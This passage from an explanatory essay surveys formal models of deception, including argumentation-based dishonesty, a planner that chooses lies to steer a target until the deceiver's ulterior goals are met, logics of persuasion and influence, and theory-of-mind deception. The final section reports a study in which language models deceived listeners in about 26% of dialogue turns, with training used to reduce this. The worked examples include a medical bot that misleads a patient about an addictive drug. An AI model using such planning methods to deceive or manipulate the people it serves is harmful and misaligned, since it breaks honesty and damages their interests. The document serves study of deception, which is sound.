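- Alice talks about her grade, as in the first version. When Bob mentions the students who failed, she says that this is just a rumour and that the noticeboard showed everyone passing. She knows of an argument that defeats this, but Bob doesn't know that she has it, so he has no further grounds for suspicion.

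In the first version, Alice's original argument was honest, and she could have defended it with the point about promotion, which she accepted. She gave a dishonest excuse instead. This let Bob raise the students who failed, a fact that until then had not counted against anything she said. She then had to answer him about the students, so she could no longer use her better defence, the point about promotion.

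### When suspicion can be cleared

Takahashi and Yokohama prove that if a listener suspects an honest argument, the speaker always has an honest excuse. The speaker accepts her argument, so she must reject every argument that attacks it, including the one the listener accuses her of hiding. To reject that one, she must accept some argument against it, which she can give as her excuse.

The proof relies on the assumption that the listener's prediction contains only arguments the speaker has. But people often wrongly suspect others of knowing something. If our car seller had bought the car second-hand and never heard about the accident, a buyer might still accuse her of hiding it. If she had no argument against the accusation, the model would label her dishonest. Takahashi and Yokohama leave predictions without this assumption to later work.

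Their second result gives a condition under which the persuader can clear the suspicion even if her arguments are dishonest. Her arguments form a tree, with the claim she wants accepted at the top, the objections to it below, her replies below those, and so on. A plan includes every objection to the arguments she uses but only one reply to each objection. The listener's prediction gives a smaller tree. Takahashi and Yokohama add some of the missing replies to it, along with objections the listener could raise once he hears those replies. The persuader can clear the suspicion if one of her plans contains a plan from this expanded tree and has a reply wherever that plan ends in an objection.

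She may finish with an argument she knows is wrong, as Alice does in the third version, provided the listener is unaware of what she is hiding. The condition guarantees only that a successful plan exists. Alice starts with the same arguments in the first two versions, but fails in the first because she chooses the wrong reply.

Even after a suspicion is cleared, persuasion succeeds only if neither side has anything left to assert or suspect and the listener accepts the original claim in his own network. Bob may know things about Charlie that he doesn't expect Alice to know. These give him no reason to suspect her, but they can still stop him from applying.

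### Simulated dialogues

Kokusho and Takahashi tested the model by computer in *Evaluation of Dishonest Argumentation based on an Opponent Model*, using trees of fewer than 20 arguments. In each case, one agent had the whole tree and the other had about half of it. One agent could predict some of the other's arguments, and the other could predict none. The researchers ran every possible dialogue in 50 cases for each of four such arrangements, and called the persuader dominant in a case if she won at least as many dialogues as she lost.

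The persuader won more dialogues when she was allowed to make dishonest arguments. Contrary to expectation, persuaders who could predict the listener's arguments were dominant in fewer cases than those who could not. Kokusho and Takahashi attribute this to differences between the listeners' own arguments. They also found no clear relationship between the agents' starting arguments and the results. The dialogues used small artificial trees and a listener with no goal of his own, so the increase in wins is weak evidence of how often dishonesty would work on people.

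They also counted wins in a second way, by treating the dialogue as a debate and judging only the arguments that the agents had stated. The two counts can differ. The second buyer, for example, knew about the accident. If he never mentions it to the seller, her argument goes unanswered and she wins the debate. But he still doesn't believe her conclusion, so the dialogue fails as persuasion.

None of these models carries a speaker's reputation over to a later conversation. *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation* (2019) partly addresses this. Its agents use one set of preferences to detect deception and another to decide which arguments to accept in public, and they can change how trustworthy they consider another agent based on what they detect.

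### Answers that have to agree

In these models, a deceiver who answers an objection has to say something new, and the listener can compare it with everything else he knows. The buyer with the unstamped service booklet shows how this can go wrong. The seller explained the missing stamp by claiming that the booklet was new, which kept her garage story consistent with his program. Suppose he then learns that the manufacturer records every replacement booklet, and he calls to ask about this one. The manufacturer has no record of it, so his program gains two lines:

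```
recorded ← new_booklet
← recorded
```

If the seller says that a garage serviced the car but drops the claim about the booklet, the buyer derives `stamped`, as he would have without her explanation. If she keeps both claims, he derives `recorded`. His constraints rule out both `stamped` and `recorded`, so no further fact she adds can make `serviced` consistent with his program. Her explanation for the missing stamp worked only until he called the manufacturer to check it, and he would have had no reason to call if she had not offered it. A seller whose car really had received a new booklet could have suggested the call herself.

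## From a false belief to the wanted action

The buyer with the service booklet called the manufacturer before he paid, and the seller lost her sale. If he had called a week later, he would have learned the same thing, but she would already have had his money. She wants him to buy the car, so she needs him to hold the false beliefs only until he pays.

K hides this step because it treats the purchase as one more conclusion that follows from the facts. A buyer can believe that the car is reliable and still prefer another one:

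```
buy ← reliable, not accident, not better_offer
reliable ← serviced
better_offer ← rival_for_sale
rival_for_sale
```

If the seller tells this sixth buyer that a garage serviced the car, his answer set becomes {rival_for_sale, better_offer, serviced, reliable}. He believes her lie and has heard nothing about an accident, but he buys the car across the road.

### Planning through the target

*Strategic Deception in Agents*, Christian's 2004 master's thesis at North Carolina State University, describes software that takes such alternatives into account. An ordinary planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. The deception planner looks for statements, true or false, that the deceiver can make to a target. The target adds these statements to its beliefs and then plans for its own goals. The resulting plan must also achieve the deceiver's separate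 goals along the way, which the thesis calls ulterior goals.

In the thesis's opening example, Danielle's car has broken down and she is walking to a gas station to phone for a tow truck. A stranger tells her that the phone there is out of order and offers her the one in his house. He is a serial killer who wants her indoors and doesn't care whether she gets the truck. In the worked version, his own phone doesn't work.

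To choose the statements, the planner uses a model of the target that contains

- its goals and the actions it can take
- what it knows, which no lie can change
- what it believes, which it gives up when told otherwise
- a way of ranking plans, here by the number of steps
- rules for what it will notice as it goes along.

The planner first looks for a candidate plan that would achieve the target's goals if the deceiver's statements were true, and that achieves the deceiver's ulterior goals along the way. The target stops as soon as it notices that a statement was false or that it can't take the next step, so it must not discover any lie before the ulterior goals are achieved. The planner then looks for competing plans that are at least as short but don't achieve the ulterior goals, and tries to block each one with another lie. If it can't, it repairs the candidate plan or looks for a new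 one.

Christian demonstrates this with a small building. The target wants to take a key to a goal room. The real route goes from the starting room through room A, where the key is, and then through room B. The deceiver wants the target to carry the key into a side room, which opens off room A and leads nowhere else. The planner produces three statements:

| Statement | True? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
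| The key is in room A. | yes | The target did not know where to find it. |
| The side room leads to the goal room. | no | The detour now looks like a route. |
| Room B does not lead to the goal room. | no | The real route now looks blocked. |

Both routes take four actions, including picking up the key, so without the third statement the target might have chosen either. The planner couldn't deny that room A leads to room B, because the target sees the exits of whatever room it is in and would discover the lie too early, when it passed through room A. The target discovers in the side room that there is no way through, but by then it has the key and is where the deceiver wants it.

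The car seller could do the same with the sixth buyer by telling him that the car across the road has been sold. He only has to believe this until he pays, so it might work if he cannot see the road from her garage.

The planner produces as few statements as it can, because any extra fact, even a true one, might help the target find a plan of its own. This reason did not come up in the search on K. The planner also assumes that the deceiver knows the actual state of the world, so every false statement it produces is a lie rather than bullshit. It can misrepresent facts but not what actions do, whereas extended abduction can also change rules. Christian lists lies about actions as a possible extension.

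The thesis reports no experiment. In the conclusion, Christian claims success in "a significant number of cases" but gives no count. Christian explains that there was no group of agents to deceive, and that adapting standard planning problems would require so many choices about what the target knows and notices that they would affect the results. Christian instead proposes three tests: running the planner on random problems, comparing its lies with lies people invent for the same situation, and asking people whether its lies would work. The run with the key therefore shows that the method can produce a sensible deception, but not how often it does.

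The deceiver can also fail even when the target matches its model. It models the target as a perfect planner, but it uses a faster planner itself, which may miss the shortest plan. The target may then find a competing plan that the deceiver missed and so did not block.

### From persuasion to choice

Christian's target always picks the shortest plan. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general account of how beliefs lead to choices. In its logic, possible courses of events are good, bad or neutral for an agent, who considers some of them plausible. An optimistic agent compares the best plausible outcome of each available action, and a pessimistic agent compares the worst.

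Suppose a buyer thinks the car might run well, which would be good, or break down, which would be bad. Keeping his money would be neutral. An optimist would buy the car without further persuasion, but the seller would have to persuade a pessimist that it won't break down. Credulous and cautious readers differ in a similar way, since one good possibility is enough for the optimist while the pessimist has to consider them all.

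In slightly simplified notation, with i as the persuader and j as the target, the main definitions are

Persuades(i, j, φ) = Kᵢ [i] X Bⱼφ

Deceives(i, j, φ) = Persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ Bᵢ X ¬φ

Influences(i, j, φ) = Kᵢ [i] X (Ratⱼ → [j]φ)

Here K stands for knowledge, B for belief and X for "next". [i] means that i's action guarantees a result that was not already inevitable. [j] means only that j's action guarantees the result. Ratⱼ means that j chooses rationally, in either the optimistic or the pessimistic sense. So a persuader knowingly makes the target believe φ, a deceiver does this while believing that φ will be false, and an influencer knowingly ensures that the target, if rational, will bring φ about.

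One of the paper's results connects persuasion with influence. Suppose the seller persuades the buyer that buying her car could turn out well and that none of his other choices would be good. If she also knows that he will be able to buy it and will choose as an optimist, she influences him to buy it. The condition about his other choices serves the same purpose as blocking competing plans. Without it, the sixth buyer could think both cars would be good, and his optimism wouldn't determine which one he takes.

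The seller also needs to know that the buyer will be rational, because the definition of influence covers only what a rational buyer will do.

In the paper's example, a bot on a medical website persuades John, who has back pain, that a drug will cure him without causing addiction, although the bot knows the drug is addictive. John takes it until his wife Ann hides the pills. Ann also influences John, but she removes an option without changing his beliefs. The paper calls this regimentation. A dealer who bought the seller's car first would prevent the buyer's purchase in the same way.

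The proof assumes, without explaining why, that John trusts the bot. One premise is that he already thinks that if the bot suggests the drug, taking it will stop the pain and will not make him addicted. This is a trust rule like the fifth buyer's, but with nothing to switch it off. The logic therefore shows how persuasion leads to action but assumes that the persuasion works. Its definition of deception likewise covers only successful attempts.

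Bonnet and colleagues also classify deception by its expected effect on the target, a factor missing from the ranking of lies and bullshit discussed earlier. Deception is malevolent if the deceiver believes that holding the false belief will be bad for the target, benevolent if she believes it will be good, and reckless if she doesn't know. The bot's deception is malevolent because the bot knows about the addiction.

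The paper's definition of smooth-talking, its counterpart to bullshit, is less successful. It requires that the persuader not know whether the claim is true. But a seller can believe, without knowing, that nobody serviced her car, and her garage story then counts as both deception and smooth-talking. Replacing "know" with "believe" in the definition would separate the two again.

### When the deceiver is unsure

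*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes a deceiver who, unlike the bot, is not certain how her target will react. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. This deceiver has one model of the target and a number for her confidence in it, whereas Hunter's opponent models list several possible targets without giving the probability of each.

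The paper's agents are Donald and Ivan, but the car seller and a buyer can take their places. The buyer is aware that he doesn't know whether a garage serviced the car, so he asks. The seller believes that he infers `reliable` from `serviced`, and she wants him to conclude `reliable`. She simulates his response to each answer and finds that he will conclude the car is reliable only if she says yes.

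The lie has the better simulated result, so she estimates its chance of success:

θ = α × β × γ

where α is the buyer's trust in her, β is her skill at communicating, including at reading his trust, and γ is her confidence in her picture of his mind. A cautious deceiver lies only if θ is at least 0.75, and a reckless one if it is at least 0.25. The buyer has a threshold for trust. A credulous buyer believes the answer if α is at least 0.25, and a sceptical one if it is at least 0.75. Below his threshold, he believes the opposite of what she says.

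In the paper's worked run, α is 0.4 and both β and γ are 0.8, so θ is about 0.26. These numbers lead to a different result for each pair of profiles:

| | Credulous buyer | Sceptical buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious seller, who tells the truth | believes the truth | wrongly concludes that the car is reliable |
| Reckless seller, who lies | wrongly concludes that the car is reliable | believes the truth |

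A sceptical buyer ends up with a false belief when the seller answers honestly, and with a true one when the seller lies. Sarkadi and colleagues call the first outcome unintended deception, and suggest that deceivers can get what they want from sceptical listeners without losing anything.

This depends on the rule that a buyer who does not trust an answer believes its opposite. The fifth buyer, who declined to add what the seller said, would have learned nothing from either answer. The rule is also hard to defend when trust is moderate. If we read α as the probability that the seller's answer is true, a sceptical buyer with α = 0.7 thinks the answer is probably true but still believes its opposite.

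A seller who foresaw this could mislead the buyer by telling the truth. Sarkadi's *Deception*, a two-page research summary from 2018, describes this as a way to deceive without lying, which works when the listener takes the speaker for a liar. The seller in the 2019 model can't plan this because she always simulates a buyer who believes her. His distrust lowers her estimate of success but doesn't change the response she imagines. To exploit his distrust, she would need a model of what he believes about her, which Sarkadi and colleagues leave for later work.

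They implemented the model in Jason, a programming language for agents, and worked out the outcomes for all four pairs of profiles. They did not test it on people, and they give no method for computing trust, skill or confidence. The thresholds matter a good deal, because even if all three were 0.9, θ would be about 0.73 and a cautious seller would still tell the truth.

### Belief as a way of acting

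So far, each model has stored the target's beliefs as a list that the modeller can inspect. A system that learns its behaviour may have no such list. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, therefore define belief through behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if

1. it acts as though it knew that the proposition was true
2. it would have acted differently had it known that the proposition was false.

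Their main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It can retreat or defend, and the target then decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets two points if the target does not attack. It also gets one point for retreating if it is weak or defending if it is strong.

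In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat, so the target never attacks. A weak signaller defends because it gets two points for defending but only one for retreating, which would bring an attack. The target acts as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, and it would attack if it knew the signaller was weak, so by the definition it believes the signaller is strong. This belief is false whenever the signaller is weak. The target need not be certain to hold it, and here the odds that the signaller is strong are only nine to one.

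We can apply the same test to the earlier buyers after they hear `serviced`, assuming that their only decision is whether to buy. (The fourth buyer's beliefs depend on how he revises them, so the table omits him.)

| Buyer | What his answer set contains about servicing and the accident | What he believes, judged by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| first | `serviced` | a garage serviced the car, and there was no accident |
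| second, who knows about the accident | `serviced`, `accident` | there was an accident |
| third, who wants a record | `serviced` | nothing about either |
| fifth, who distrusts the seller | nothing about either | no garage serviced the car |

The second and third buyers have `serviced` in their answer sets, but they would refuse the car whether or not a garage had serviced it. Their behaviour doesn't depend on the claim, so they don't believe it in this sense. This definition of belief is reasonable if the seller's lies matter only because they might produce a sale, but not if we want to know what the second buyer will tell his friends about the car.

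The fifth buyer's row is more awkward because the definition counts his lack of opinion about servicing as a belief that nobody serviced the car. He acts just as he would if he knew that nobody had, and he would have bought the car if he had known that somebody had. An answer set distinguishes having no opinion from believing that nobody serviced the car.

The same feature is an advantage for the first buyer, to whom the formula for deception by withholding did not apply. Judged by his behaviour, though, he believes there was no accident, because he buys the car and would not have bought it if he had known about the accident. A rule with `not accident` in its body makes him act as though `¬accident` were true.

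Ward and colleagues then say that a signaller deceives a target about φ if

- the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision
- the target believes φ, and φ is false
- the signaller does not believe φ.

The first condition concerns a decision rather than a belief, which fits a seller who wants a sale. It also excludes a submarine that honestly reports a minefield's position but whose message is garbled by noise, because the submarine did not intend the resulting mistaken decision. The third condition excludes a tennis umpire who sincerely misjudges a ball.

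Since the signaller's beliefs also depend on behaviour, the third condition can count as deception what was an honest mistake under the earlier definitions. Suppose the seller wrongly thinks that a garage serviced the car, but would have said so whatever she thought. Her answer set contains `serviced`, so by the earlier definitions she is making an honest mistake. Judged by her behaviour, she doesn't believe it, since she would have said the same thing had she known it was false. If the buyer takes the car, she has therefore deceived him. One could defend this verdict by arguing that her honesty was an accident, but it makes deception depend partly on what she would have done in other circumstances.

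Sarkadi doubts that behaviour can reveal deception. If you hate tea but drink it every day in front of a friend so that he will think you like it, then your liking tea is the best explanation of what he sees. The behavioural definition avoids part of this objection because it also depends on what you would do if things were different. But your friend can't observe that, and would need a model of you to infer it. Ward and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to identify beliefs and intentions from behaviour. They also note that treating belief as all or nothing may be less precise than measuring it by degrees.

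### How far a listener's beliefs move

A measure of the second kind appeared in October 2025. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, studied conversations between pairs of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. One model played the speaker, for example somebody trying to get a buyer to view a house, and the other played a listener with no instructions to be suspicious. Their measure, belief misalignment, compares the listener's beliefs with the truth before and after the conversation:

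misalignment = (‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁) / n

φ is a list of facts, each coded as 1 if true and 0 if false. b₀ and bₙ are the listener's beliefs about those facts before the conversation and after the speaker's n statements, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the differences. A positive score means the listener ended up further from the truth.

In the car example, `serviced` is false (coded 0) and `accident` is true (coded 1). Suppose a buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 that a garage serviced the car and 0.2 that it has been in an accident. His distance from the truth is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. The seller then tells the garage story in two statements, which raises the buyer's belief in `serviced` to 0.9. The distance is now 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. The score is the increase in distance divided by the number of statements, 0.4 / 2 = 0.2.

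The accident adds nothing to this score, because her silence did not change his belief about it. The measure therefore misses the kind of withholding that Ward's definition covers. It does count half-truths, such as the remark about new tyres, if reliability is on the list of facts. The score does not depend on what the speaker believes or intends, so an honest mistake scores as much as a lie.

To check the measure against human judgement, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate the deceptiveness of 60 conversations, 15 from each of four tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788, the highest of the five measures tested. The next highest were the amount by which the listener's beliefs changed in any direction, at 0.738, and the share of statements that another language model labelled deceptive, at 0.672. The raters were onlookers, and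 a language model estimated the listener's beliefs from the conversation. The result is evidence that the measure tracks what people call deceptive, but it doesn't show that anybody was deceived.

The paper's best-known figure is that language models behaved deceptively in about 26% of dialogue turns, even when their instructions seemed harmless. This figure appears to come from the share of statements judged deceptive, which averages 26% over the four tasks, and not from belief misalignment. Without instructions to deceive, misalignment averaged 0.41 after rescaling to a range of 0 to 1, which is not a percentage of turns. The eight models tested, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and versions of Llama 3.1, date from 2024 or earlier, so neither figure should be assumed to hold for current systems.

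The researchers also used the measure as a penalty when training a model to persuade a buyer to view a house. Misalignment was 0.11, which is 77.6% lower than the 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version of the same model. They report no significant loss of performance, but the average task score fell from 0.53 to 0.40. The size of that loss is uncertain because scores varied widely between conversations. Still, a speaker who may no longer mislead buyers would presumably persuade fewer of them to view the house.
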